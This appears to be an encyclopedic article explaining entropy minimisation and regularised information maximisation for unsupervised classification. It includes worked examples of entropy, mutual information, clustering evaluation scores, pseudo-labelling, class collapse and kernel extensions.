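# Entropy minimisation and regularised information maximisation: unsupervised classification and its spurious classes

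## Sorting examples into classes without labels

Unsupervised classification trains a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, on examples without labels. Supervised training adjusts the classifier's predictions to match labels that people have given the examples. Entropy minimisation instead adjusts the classifier until its predictions on the unlabelled examples are nearly certain. Regularised information maximisation (RIM) also rewards confident predictions, and adds a reward for using the classes evenly and a penalty on the classifier's complexity. Researchers have applied methods of this family to photographs, handwritten digits, news articles, protein structures and recordings from a rat's brain.

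Neither method specifies what the classes should mean. A classifier can therefore score well on either objective by learning spurious classes, which follow noise or incidental features instead of the categories the user wants. Much of the later research on these methods is about ruling out such classes.

### Probabilities over K classes

The classifiers in question return a probability for each of K classes, K being a number that the user fixes in advance. The model first computes K raw scores, s₁ to s_K, which can be any real numbers. In the simplest case each score is a weighted sum of the input's features; in a deep network, many layers of computation come first. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

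p(y = k | x) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

Here x is the input and y is the class. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K results add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 2.2 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 5.2 and 3, namely 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier assigns each example to the class with the highest probability. The class numbers are arbitrary, since swapping class 1 and class 2 throughout leaves the grouping unchanged.

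### Modelling the classes, or only the boundaries

Grouping unlabelled examples is usually called clustering. The oldest clustering methods are generative, meaning that they describe what the members of each class look like and derive the boundaries between classes from those descriptions. K-means, the most common of them, describes each class by a central point. It assigns every example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the examples assigned to it, and repeats, which reduces the total squared distance between examples and their centres.

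A Gaussian mixture describes a class more fully, as a bell-shaped cloud with a centre, a spread and a share of the data. Fitting it means finding the clouds under which the observed data are most probable. Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, compare this to stretching a ready-made template until it fits. The probability that an example belongs to a class then comes from Bayes' theorem:

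p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Discriminative clustering trains p(y | x) directly, as a softmax classifier, and makes no assumption about how the data arose. *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona) describes such techniques as ones that "represent the boundaries or distinctions between categories". Their appeal is flexibility, since a neural network can learn a boundary of almost any shape. K-means can draw only straight boundaries, so it cannot separate two concentric rings of points, and a Gaussian mixture groups points wrongly when the real classes are not roughly elliptical.

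Modelling two classes as Gaussian clouds with the same spread gives a straight boundary and class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so a linear softmax classifier can express the same split. The two methods can still choose different lines because they use different criteria. Zhang and Boykov (2023), in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM*, ran k-means and a linear softmax classifier on the same points in the plane, with two classes and nearly the same number of parameters. K-means returned two compact groups. The softmax classifier, which they trained to make confident and balanced predictions, returned two groups of equal size, with the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. They show that the methods agree when the true groups are round Gaussian blobs, the case that textbook illustrations tend to use.

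A discriminative model does not model p(x), so it cannot be fitted by maximising the likelihood of the data, the standard method for generative models. Ohl and colleagues point out that the share of the data in each class can still be estimated by averaging the classifier's predictions over the dataset. An objective for discriminative clustering can therefore use only the predictions and their average.

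### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over K classes it is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has probability one and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is 0.693 nats.

Two entropies matter for a classifier, and they differ in the order of the steps. Conditional entropy takes the entropy of the prediction for each of the N examples and then averages:

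conditional entropy = (1/N) Σᵢ H(p(y | xᵢ))

It is low when the classifier is confident about each example. Label entropy averages the predictions first and then takes the entropy of that average, written p̄:

label entropy = H(p̄), where p̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ)

It is high when the classifier spreads the dataset evenly over the classes. Mutual information is the difference:

mutual information = label entropy − conditional entropy

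The mutual information between the input and the predicted class measures how much information the predicted class gives about the input. It is zero when the classifier makes the same prediction for every input, and at most ln K, where K is the number of classes. John Bridle and colleagues proposed training classifiers to maximise it in the early 1990s.

For example, suppose a dataset has eight pictures, four of the digit 0 and four of the digit 1. Two of the zeros and two of the ones are speckled with stray dots. If a two-class classifier gives the right digit probability 0.9 on every picture, its predictions are (0.9, 0.1) for four pictures and (0.1, 0.9) for the other four.

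- The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the label entropy is ln 2 = 0.693.
- Each single prediction has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so the conditional entropy is 0.325.
- The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

A classifier that was certain of every digit would reach the maximum mutual information of 0.693. One that assigned probabilities (0.5, 0.5) to every picture would also have a label entropy of 0.693, but its conditional entropy would be the same, so its mutual information would be zero. One that assigned (0.9, 0.1) to all eight pictures would also have zero mutual information, because both entropies would be 0.325.

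Zhang and Boykov present the formula above alongside an equivalent one, the entropy of the data minus the entropy of the data within each class. This second form also gives 0.368. If we know only that a picture is one of the eight faces, the uncertainty is ln 8 = 2.079 nats. Once we also know the predicted class, each of the four likely pictures has probability 0.225 and each of the others 0.025, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.368 to 1.711 nats. Generative methods use the second form because they model the data within each class.

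Mutual information does not depend on whether the classes correspond to digits, so a classifier that sorted the pictures by speckle with the same confidence would score the same.

### Scoring against held-back labels

To find out whether a classifier has found digits or speckles, researchers test on datasets that do have labels, keep the labels out of training and compare afterwards. Since class numbers are arbitrary, the comparison needs a rule for deciding which cluster stands for which class. (A cluster here is a group that the classifier has formed, and a class is a group in the true labels.)

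Matching accuracy is the most common score. Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, define it as

accuracy = max over m of (1/N) × (number of examples whose label equals m(cluster))

where m runs over all one-to-one pairings of clusters with classes. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all. Because the score takes the best pairing, its floor is above zero. With K clusters and K classes it can never fall below 1/K, and when the classes are unequal in size, a classifier can score well above 1/K without telling any of them apart. In a set of 10,000 Reuters news articles that Hu and colleagues used, the largest of the four classes holds 43% of the articles, so a classifier that put every article in one class would score 43%. One of the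 variants they tested scored 42.9% there.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids the pairing step by looking at pairs of examples. The plain Rand index is the fraction of all pairs on which the clustering and the labels agree, either because both put the two examples together or because both keep them apart. Sorting the eight pictures by speckle gives 28 pairs. Clustering and labels both join 4 of them and both separate 8, which makes a Rand index of 12/28 = 0.43. That looks like partial success, although the speckle says nothing about the digit. The adjustment subtracts what chance would deliver:

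ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (maximum Rand index − expected Rand index)

A random grouping with the same group sizes has an expected Rand index of 0.51 here, so the ARI is (0.43 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = −0.17. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, the ARI ranges from −0.5 to 1.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022) lists a third standard score, normalised mutual information (NMI). NMI is twice the mutual information between clusters and true labels, divided by the sum of their entropies (*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, 2026). This is not the mutual information that training maximises. The table gives all of the scores for five ways of sorting the eight pictures. "Majority accuracy" assigns each cluster the label most common among its members, so several clusters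 may share a class.

| Sorting | Clusters | Matching accuracy (one-to-one) | Majority accuracy | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By digit | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By speckle | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| By digit and speckle | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Every picture alone | 8 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| All in one cluster | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The number of clusters strongly affects the scores, and in different directions. Sorting by digit and speckle never mixes a zero with a one, yet one-to-one matching gives it the same 0.50 as sorting by speckle alone. When there are more clusters than classes, this matching counts every example in a leftover cluster as an error, as *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) explains. Majority accuracy has the opposite problem, because splitting a cluster can never lower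 it, and a useless clustering with one picture per cluster gets a perfect score. NMI gives that clustering 0.50, and scikit-learn's documentation warns that NMI tends to rise with the number of clusters whether or not the agreement is real. ARI is the only one of the four scores that gives the useless clustering zero. But like all scores that do not match clusters to classes, it does not show the user which cluster corresponds to which class, as *J-Score* (2021) points out.

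Most benchmark studies avoid the issue by setting K to the true number of classes, as Hu and colleagues did. That number is itself label information, which someone with truly unlabelled data would not have. *SCAN* (2020), which introduced an image-clustering method of the same name, also tested twice as many clusters as classes. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but rose from 45.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR100-20, whose 20 classes each pool several kinds of object. The paper's explanation is that extra clusters suit classes with a lot of internal variety, which is plausible. But the scoring rule also changed, from one-to-one to many-to-one, and the paper says in a footnote that the comparison is "not entirely fair". The two figures don't show how much of the nine-point gain comes from the change of rule. Mixed scoring rules are still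 in use, as in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, which uses one-to-one matching where the numbers of clusters and classes agree and majority labels for one particular method.

Gomes and colleagues plotted ARI over a range of cluster numbers for every method they compared. On a set of 4,127 chemical compounds with two classes, active or inactive in an anti-cancer screen, their own method matched the labels best when it found five clusters, which a comparison at K = 2 alone would not have shown.

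Many-to-one accuracy can be high merely because the same labels are used to match clusters to classes and then to score the result, as with the eight single-picture clusters. Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a classifier with 20 clusters on ten handwritten digits, then used 100 labelled pictures held out from the training data, about five per cluster, to assign each cluster its most frequent digit. He calls this "half-shot learning", which is fair because the training used no labels but the reported error rate depends on 100 of them. *Beyond Cats and Dogs* (2020) likewise computed the mapping for its extra clusters on training data and measured accuracy on separate validation data. However, it reported only the output layer with the best validation accuracy, and using the validation labels for this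 selection raises the reported figure.

Even a careful score is limited by the labels it uses. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes data in which two labelled classes overlap so heavily that they look like a single cloud. An algorithm that reports one group describes the data well but scores poorly against the labels. A low ARI can thus mean that the classifier found a spurious class, or that the labels separate examples that form one group in the data. Outside benchmarks there are no labels, which leaves internal scores such as the silhouette, which compares each example's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Ohl and colleagues caution that these scores also assume a definition of a cluster, which may differ from the one the classifier is based on.

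## Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation is most familiar as a supplement to labels. In semi-supervised learning, people have labelled a few examples and left the rest unlabelled, and the aim is a better classifier than the labelled few would give on their own. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed choosing the classifier's parameters θ to maximise

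C(θ) = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − λ Σⱼ H(p(y | xⱼ))

where i runs over the labelled examples and j over the unlabelled ones. The first sum is the log-likelihood, which is high when the classifier gives the true labels a high probability. The second is the conditional entropy of the unlabelled examples multiplied by their number. The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary supervised training.

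### Where the entropy term comes from

Without the second sum, unlabelled examples would have no effect on a discriminative classifier. The likelihood of an example with an unknown label is the probability that it belongs to one of the K classes, which is 1 for any parameters, so its log-likelihood is always 0. Unlabelled data can help only if the modeller assumes some relation between where examples lie and their classes.

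Grandvalet and Bengio took their assumption from older statistical results showing that unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap. Anyone who expects unlabelled data to help should therefore expect the classes to be well separated. Conditional entropy measures the overlap, because even the best classifier is uncertain about an example in a region that two classes share.

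They wrote the expectation down as a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values that expresses a belief held before seeing the labels. Their only requirement was that the conditional entropy should have some small average value. Many priors meet this requirement, and the maximum entropy principle selects the one that assumes nothing further:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−λ × conditional entropy)

The most probable parameters maximise the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, which gives the log-likelihood minus λ times the conditional entropy. The exact conditional entropy depends on p(x), which a discriminative classifier does not model, so Grandvalet and Bengio used the average over the unlabelled examples instead. (The objective above has a sum in place of the average, which only rescales λ.)

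This makes it an odd prior, because its form depends on the data. *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (2020) objects that the entropy term is not a principled log-likelihood, so it can only be combined with the supervised objective in a weighted sum whose weight has to be tuned. Grandvalet and Bengio tuned this weight, λ, by ten-fold cross-validation, which requires labels.

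The average entropy over examples also approximates the true entropy only if the classifier changes smoothly between them. A classifier that switches abruptly between classes can be certain at every example even if its decision boundary runs through a dense region of the data. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added a smoothness penalty.

### What the first experiments found

They began with artificial data, where they could control how much the classes overlapped. The two classes were Gaussian clouds in 50 dimensions. The distance between the clouds set the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, which ranged from 1% to 20%. The training sets had 50, 100 or 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. The classifier was logistic regression, the two-class form of the linear softmax classifier. The table shows the error averaged over all 75 settings.

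| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, labelled and unlabelled examples | 15.6% |
| Logistic regression, labelled examples only | 14.9% |
| Logistic regression with the entropy term | 14.1% |
| Logistic regression, every label known | 10.4% |
| Best possible classifier | 7.7% |

On average, the entropy term removed less than a fifth of the extra error caused by missing labels. The gains depended strongly on class overlap and were largest when the Bayes error was low, as the theory predicts. At a Bayes error of 5% and with 50 labelled examples, the error fell from 10.8% with 50 unlabelled examples to 8.3% with 1,500.

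The Gaussian mixture did worse than training on the labelled data alone, even though it was the correct model for these clouds and was fitted starting from the true parameters. It has many more parameters to estimate, and it beat the entropy method only when unlabelled examples outnumbered labelled ones by 100 to 1. When Grandvalet and Bengio drew 2% of the points from a much wider cloud, the mixture became worse than label-only training at every sample size, while the entropy method kept improving.

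They then broke the assumption on purpose. They kept the two clouds but made the class depend on which of two coordinates was larger, so the true boundary ran through the middle of both clouds. More unlabelled data made the mixture model steadily worse. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labels alone, because cross-validation had set λ close to zero. This is reassuring for semi-supervised learning but much less so for unsupervised classification, where there are no labels for cross-validation to use in finding that λ should be zero.

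The gain on real pictures was slight. The task was to recognise seven facial expressions in 375 photographs, a tenth of them labelled. The error rate fell from 53.6 ± 1.3% to 52.0 ± 1.9%, compared with about 20% for people. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar labelled picture, had an error rate of 63.1%. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest that it matched pictures of the same person instead of the same expression, since the collection has several photographs of each face.

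### How each step moves a prediction

With two classes, one number determines the prediction. This is the logit a, the difference between the two raw scores. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), so the classifier leans towards class 1 when a is positive and towards class 2 when it is negative. The derivative of the entropy H follows from the chain rule:

dH/dp = ln((1 − p)/p) = −a

dp/da = p(1 − p)

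dH/da = −a · p(1 − p)

Training lowers the entropy by moving a against the derivative, by a small multiple of a · p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the change has the same sign as a, and the prediction moves further towards the class it already favours. The formula doesn't depend on the true class, so training strengthens a wrong prediction as much as an equally confident right one.

If a = 0.5, then p = 0.622 and p(1 − p) = 0.235, so the negative gradient of the entropy with respect to a is 0.5 × 0.235 = 0.118. With a step size of 1, gradient descent raises a to 0.618 and p to 0.650, and the entropy drops from 0.663 to 0.648 nats.

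| Logit a | Probability p | Entropy (nats) | Push a · p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.118 |
| 1.54 | 0.823 | 0.466 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

The push is strongest at |a| = 1.54, where its derivative, p(1 − p)(1 − a(2p − 1)), is zero. The push is zero for an example exactly on the boundary and approaches zero as the classifier becomes certain, so moderately confident examples have the most influence on where the boundary goes. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) treats the fading influence of confident examples as a defect, because their predictions are the most likely to be right.

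For more than two classes, *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the general formula, in which the push on the score of class c is p_c(ln p_c + H). The push is positive for every class whose probability exceeds e⁻ᴴ. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, then H = 1.010 and the threshold is 0.364. The first two scores are pushed up, by 0.095 and 0.038, and the third is pushed down by 0.133. Entropy minimisation first suppresses the least likely class and then widens the lead of the most likely one.

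### Pseudo-labels

Self-training is an older method that gives nearly the same result as entropy minimisation. A classifier trains on the labelled examples, assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and trains again using those labels. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) traces the idea to the 1960s, and Grandvalet and Bengio equate it with their objective at λ = 1.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied entropy minimisation to deep networks. At every update, the most probable class for each unlabelled example becomes its pseudo-label, and the network trains on the pseudo-labels as if they were true. On handwritten digits with 600 labels, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. It also reduced the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled digits from 0.035 to 0.007. Lee considers the method "in effect equivalent" to adding an entropy term.

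Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation push in the same direction, but with different force. When a is positive, the pseudo-label is class 1, the loss is −ln p, and the push is 1 − p. At a = 0.5 this is 0.378, more than three times the push from entropy. Just above a = 0, the push from the pseudo-label is almost 0.5 and the push from entropy is almost zero. Pseudo-labels therefore push the classifier much harder than entropy does on the examples it is least sure about. Lee kept the weight of the unlabelled examples at zero early in training and then raised it slowly.

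Later methods often use one of the two mechanisms as a component. *MixMatch* (2019) trains on a "sharpened" version of the network's own prediction, with the larger probabilities raised and the smaller ones lowered, and describes this as implicit entropy minimisation. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) concludes that entropy minimisation is not competitive on its own but can give state-of-the-art results when combined with other approaches.

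Ma and colleagues also found that plain entropy minimisation mostly did worse than FreeMatch, a newer method built on pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, entropy minimisation with a few labels per class reached 72.6% accuracy and FreeMatch reached 82.6%. On satellite images, the accuracies were 76.5% and 95.8%. On microscope images of tissue, entropy minimisation reached 47.3% and FreeMatch 45.6%, but this difference is within the variation between runs.

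### The cluster assumption

All of these methods depend on the cluster assumption, which *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* states in two equivalent forms. Examples in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class, and the boundary between classes should lie in a region with few examples. The forms are equivalent because a boundary through a crowded region would split a cluster between two classes. The book gives the example of telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, where a digit exactly on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. The assumption only rules out clusters that contain several classes, so a class can still consist of several clusters.

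Entropy minimisation can fail on ordinary data. Suppose the examples are single numbers x, half from a class centred on −1 and half from a class centred on +1, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. By the formula that Ohl and colleagues give for two Gaussians of equal spread, the true logit is a = 2x, so the best boundary is at x = 0, with an error of 16%. But the two classes together form a single hump that also peaks at x = 0, so the best boundary goes through the densest part of the data.

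The true classifier has a conditional entropy of 0.356 nats here. If we keep its slope and move its boundary to x = −3, the conditional entropy falls to 0.090, although the classifier then assigns 99% of the examples to one class and has an error of 49%. For a classifier of this slope, the correct boundary gives the highest conditional entropy of any position.

Entropy minimisation can also keep the boundary at x = 0 and make the classifier steeper. With a = 4x instead of 2x, an example at x = 0.5 gets a probability of 0.88, when the true probability is 0.73. Grandvalet and Bengio accept this distortion in an earlier working paper, *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy* (2004). They note that the method drives probabilities towards 0 and 1, which biases them even when the boundary improves.

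Entropy minimisation can fail with a flexible network even where the assumption holds. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) tested it on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two crescents with a clear gap between them. A boundary through the gap would give low entropy, but so would one that winds around individual points, if the network is extremely confident at each of them. The network learned the second kind of boundary by making its logits larger. After 1,000 training steps it was extremely confident at every point, and the boundary cut through the unlabelled data.

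### Collapse without labels

*Entropy Regularization*, a 2006 book chapter by Grandvalet and Bengio, proves that a linear two-class classifier trained on their objective approaches the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example, labelled or not. The proof assumes that a straight boundary can separate the labelled examples, and it lets the weights grow without limit. Labelled examples from both classes keep the boundary between them. Without labels, the boundary can move outside the data, where it can always get further from the nearest example.

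Collapse is then the best solution available. Suppose the logit is a = w·x + b, and we penalise the size of the weights w but not the constant b, as Gomes and colleagues do. With w = 0 and a very large b, the classifier puts every example in class 1 with near certainty, so the entropy is practically zero and the penalty is exactly zero. Any classifier that splits the data needs non-zero weights, so it has a positive penalty and scores worse. Without the penalty, collapse only ties with other solutions, because a sufficiently confident classifier can bring its entropy close to zero with any boundary that misses the examples.

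Minimising entropy by gradient descent can move every example into the class that starts with the majority. Suppose six examples have a logit of +1 and four have −1, and the classifier can change only b. Each example's gradient has magnitude 0.197 and favours the class the example is already in, so the six outweigh the four and b rises. As the four negative logits rise towards zero, their gradients weaken, and once they cross zero, their gradients also push b up. All ten examples end up in class 1. Ma and colleagues describe the same bias towards the dominant classes, and *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) finds it when trained classifiers adapt to new medical images.

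Equal groups are safe only if the classifier is already confident. With five examples on each side of the boundary, the pushes on b cancel, but suppose b drifts slightly upwards. If the logits are within ±1.54, the group moving away from the boundary pushes harder than the group moving towards it, and the drift grows. Beyond ±1.54, the group nearer the boundary pushes harder and corrects the drift. An untrained network usually starts with logits near zero, so it lacks this protection. But its weights can also grow during training, and whether it becomes confident about two groups or puts every example in one class depends on where it starts.

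This probably explains why some early work without labels succeeded. Before Grandvalet and Bengio's paper, Roberts, Everson and Rezek derived the same quantity as a clustering criterion in *Minimum Entropy Data Partitioning*, by looking for classes whose densities overlap as little as possible. They fitted a mixture of about 20 Gaussians to the data, then grouped these fixed Gaussians into classes to minimise the entropy. The method separated a central blob from the ring around it without error, and misplaced only 3 of 150 iris flowers and 4 of 178 wines.

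Putting all the clouds in one class would have given zero entropy, lower than any division into overlapping classes can give. The good groupings must therefore have been local minima, solutions that no small change improves, and the search stopped at them. Fixing the clouds in advance also ruled out boundaries that wiggle around single points.

Gomes and colleagues use a toy dataset with three clusters to show that a softmax classifier without such constraints tends to lose classes that have no labelled examples, because removing a boundary lowers conditional entropy. They prevent this by also rewarding the classifier for using the classes evenly.

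## Information maximisation and its regularised form

The reward for using the classes evenly predates Grandvalet and Bengio's objective by more than a decade. In *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1991), Bridle, Heading and MacKay looked for a way to use any classifier network to analyse unlabelled data. An earlier method of Bridle's worked for one kind of network, which has a reference point for each class and scores the class by minus the squared distance between the input and that point. The method doubles the network's outputs and trains on them as if they were labels (the "phantom targets"), which gives the same gradient as fitting a Gaussian mixture by maximum likelihood. This equivalence fails if the classes can have different spreads, so the three wanted a criterion that uses only the output probabilities.

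### Firm but fair

Their starting point was that the predicted class should retain as much information about the input as possible. The mutual information between the class c and the input x is the average, over both, of

ln [p(c, x) / (p(c) p(x))]

A discriminative classifier does not model p(x). But p(c, x) equals p(x) p(c | x), so p(x) cancels inside the logarithm. Averaging over the N training examples, and writing p̄ₖ for the average predicted probability of class k, gives

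mutual information = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ p(k | xᵢ) ln [p(k | xᵢ) / p̄ₖ]

The logarithm of the ratio splits into ln p(k | xᵢ) and −ln p̄ₖ. The first part adds up to minus the conditional entropy. In the second, only p(k | xᵢ) varies from example to example, and its average is p̄ₖ, so this part adds up to the label entropy, −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ.

Bridle and colleagues call a classifier firm if its conditional entropy is low and fair if its label entropy is high. Either property alone is trivial to achieve: putting every example in one class makes a classifier firm, and giving all classes the same probability makes it fair. Maximising mutual information rules out both solutions, but Bridle and colleagues warned that a flexible model could still reach the maximum by dividing the data into arbitrary groups of equal size. Since p̄ₖ depends on the whole dataset, each training step takes two passes through the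 data, one to average the predictions and one to compute the gradient.

They demonstrated the criterion on 30 points drawn from a single round Gaussian cloud in the plane, using a reference-point network with ten classes. The ten reference points started as random draws from the same cloud. During training, the reference points moved out of the data into a circle around it, and the network divided the plane into regions with roughly equal numbers of data points.

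A k-means centre would not move away from its examples like this, because k-means minimises the distance between them. In the network, the reference points matter only through the probabilities they produce. Take two reference points on a line, at d and −d. The scores of an input x are −(x − d)² and −(x + d)², which differ by 4dx. The boundary is at x = 0 for any d, but moving the points apart makes the predictions firmer. An example at x = 0.5 has a probability of 0.88 of belonging to the class at d when d = 1, and 0.998 when d = 3. In the demonstration, fairness fell somewhat as firmness rose. Bridle and colleagues report that this usually happens, and mention giving the two terms different weights.

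A single cloud does not contain ten groups, so the ten regions exist only because the network had ten classes to fill. Bridle and colleagues still considered the result reasonable, and attributed this to the simplicity of the network, which cannot draw contorted boundaries. They recommended regularisation for more complex networks but did not test any.

### The RIM objective

Gomes and colleagues added the regulariser in 2010. Their classifier is a linear softmax with a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class, so that p(k | x) is proportional to exp(wₖ·x + bₖ). Training maximises

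F = label entropy − conditional entropy − λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The last term is an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of each weight and is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights. The user sets λ before training. On the toy dataset with three clusters where entropy minimisation alone removed boundaries, maximising mutual information without the penalty split the data into too many classes. The full objective found the three clusters.

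A small case shows what the penalty does. Suppose half the examples lie at x = −m and half at x = m, and the two classes have weights w/2 and −w/2. The logit is then wx and the penalty is λw²/2. With p for the probability that an example gives to its favoured class, the derivative of F is

dF/dw = w [m² p(1 − p) − λ]

The product p(1 − p) is largest at w = 0, where it equals 0.25. If λ is at least m²/4, the derivative is therefore never positive for w > 0, so the best weight is zero and the classifier does not separate the two groups. If λ is smaller, the weight grows until p(1 − p) = λ/m². For groups at ±1, λ = 0.1 gives a probability of 0.89 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.99. For groups at ±0.5, λ = 0.1 is above the threshold of 0.0625, so the groups merge. The penalty thus limits how confident the classifier can become and determines how far apart two groups must be to count as two classes.

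Zhang and Boykov prove a more precise result for linear classifiers with two classes. As the penalty λ approaches zero, the split with the widest gap has the lowest conditional entropy among all the splits that the user allows, for instance all the balanced ones. The proof extends an older largest-margin result for logistic regression on fully labelled data. A larger λ blurs the boundary, and the best split is then the one whose blurred zone overlaps least with the data, which may not be the one with the widest gap.

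Zhang and Boykov also dispute a published claim that a regularised objective of this kind is equivalent to a soft form of k-means. They trace the claim to a proof that omits the softmax denominator, and give a counterexample with elongated groups. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) repeats the claim, as do Ohl and colleagues. If the claim were true in general, RIM with a linear classifier would offer little that k-means does not.

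### What each factor of the gradient does

Gomes and colleagues maximise F with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients. With pₖᵢ for the probability of class k on example i, the gradient for the weights of class k is

∂F/∂wₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ pₖᵢ [ln(pₖᵢ / p̄ₖ) − Dᵢ] − 2λwₖ

where Dᵢ = Σ_c p_cᵢ ln(p_cᵢ / p̄_c)

- The input xᵢ gives the direction in which the example moves the weights.
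- The probability pₖᵢ makes an example matter to a class only as far as the classifier already assigns it there.
- The logarithm compares the probability of class k for this example with the average probability of class k. It is positive when the example belongs to the class more than a typical example does.
- Dᵢ is the example's own contribution to the mutual information. Subtracting it makes the pushes on the K scores add up to zero.
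- The last term shrinks the weights towards zero.

The gradient for bₖ is the same without xᵢ and without the shrinking term.

With two classes, the push from mutual information on an example's logit a simplifies to p(1 − p)(a − ā), where ā is the logit of the average prediction. Entropy minimisation has the same formula without ā. Suppose an example has probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and the average prediction over the dataset is (0.8, 0.2). The example's logit is 0.405, so entropy minimisation pushes it towards class 1 with strength 0.097. The logit of the average prediction is 1.386, so mutual information pushes the example towards class 2 with strength 0.235. Mutual information pushes an example towards class 1 only if its probability of class 1 is above the average.

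This is enough to prevent the collapse in the earlier example with six logits of +1 and four of −1, where entropy minimisation moved all ten examples into one class by raising b. With the average included, b rises only to about 0.06, which leaves the two groups in separate classes. Any further rise would lower the label entropy by more than it lowers the conditional entropy.

Each gradient evaluation takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of examples, classes and features, since Dᵢ needs computing only once per example. Gomes and colleagues usually saw convergence within a few hundred iterations. But F has many local maxima, and L-BFGS stops at whichever one it reaches, so the result depends on the starting point.

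### How the number of classes comes out

At a maximum the gradient is zero, which means that

wₖ = Σᵢ αₖᵢ xᵢ, with αₖᵢ = pₖᵢ [ln(pₖᵢ / p̄ₖ) − Dᵢ] / (2λN)

If a class has no examples, all its pₖᵢ are practically zero, so its αₖᵢ are zero and its weight vector is too, and the class adds nothing to the penalty. The constant bₖ is not penalised, so it can fall as far as necessary to keep the class empty.

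RIM can thus start with too many classes and lose the extra ones during training. Gomes and colleagues first split the data into many small clusters with k-means or a similar algorithm. They then train an ordinary supervised classifier on the cluster labels for a few iterations and maximise F starting from that classifier. On the toy dataset they started with 50 classes, and only three still had examples at the end. Fifty evenly used, confident classes could have reached a mutual information of ln 50 = 3.91 nats, compared with ln 3 = 1.10 for three. Training did not keep the extra classes because dividing a compact cluster confidently takes very large weights, which the regulariser penalises, as with the groups at ±0.5 above.

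A larger λ typically leaves fewer classes. The user no longer chooses K directly, but still has to choose λ. F cannot be used to choose λ because its maximum always rises as λ falls, so the user has to rely on internal scores such as the silhouette. Ohl and colleagues point out that silhouettes computed from the original distances are misleading when RIM uses a kernel (described below), because it then separates the examples in a different space. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* notes that researchers have seldom studied choosing the number of clusters by maximising mutual information.

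### Kernels for curved boundaries

A linear classifier can draw only straight boundaries. The formula for wₖ offers a way round this. If the weights are a weighted sum of the examples, the score wₖ·x is a weighted sum of the inner products xᵢ·x, and the classifier needs nothing else about the data. A kernel is a function K(xᵢ, x) that measures the similarity of two examples and equals their inner product in some other, often much larger, feature space. Gomes and colleagues replace every inner product with a kernel and train the coefficients αₖᵢ directly. The penalty becomes

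λ Σₖ Σᵢⱼ αₖᵢ αₖⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With a kernel, boundaries that are straight in the feature space can curve in the original one. Examples no longer need coordinates, so RIM can group molecules as long as a kernel can compare them. Classes disappear during training as before. However, computing the gradient now takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples.

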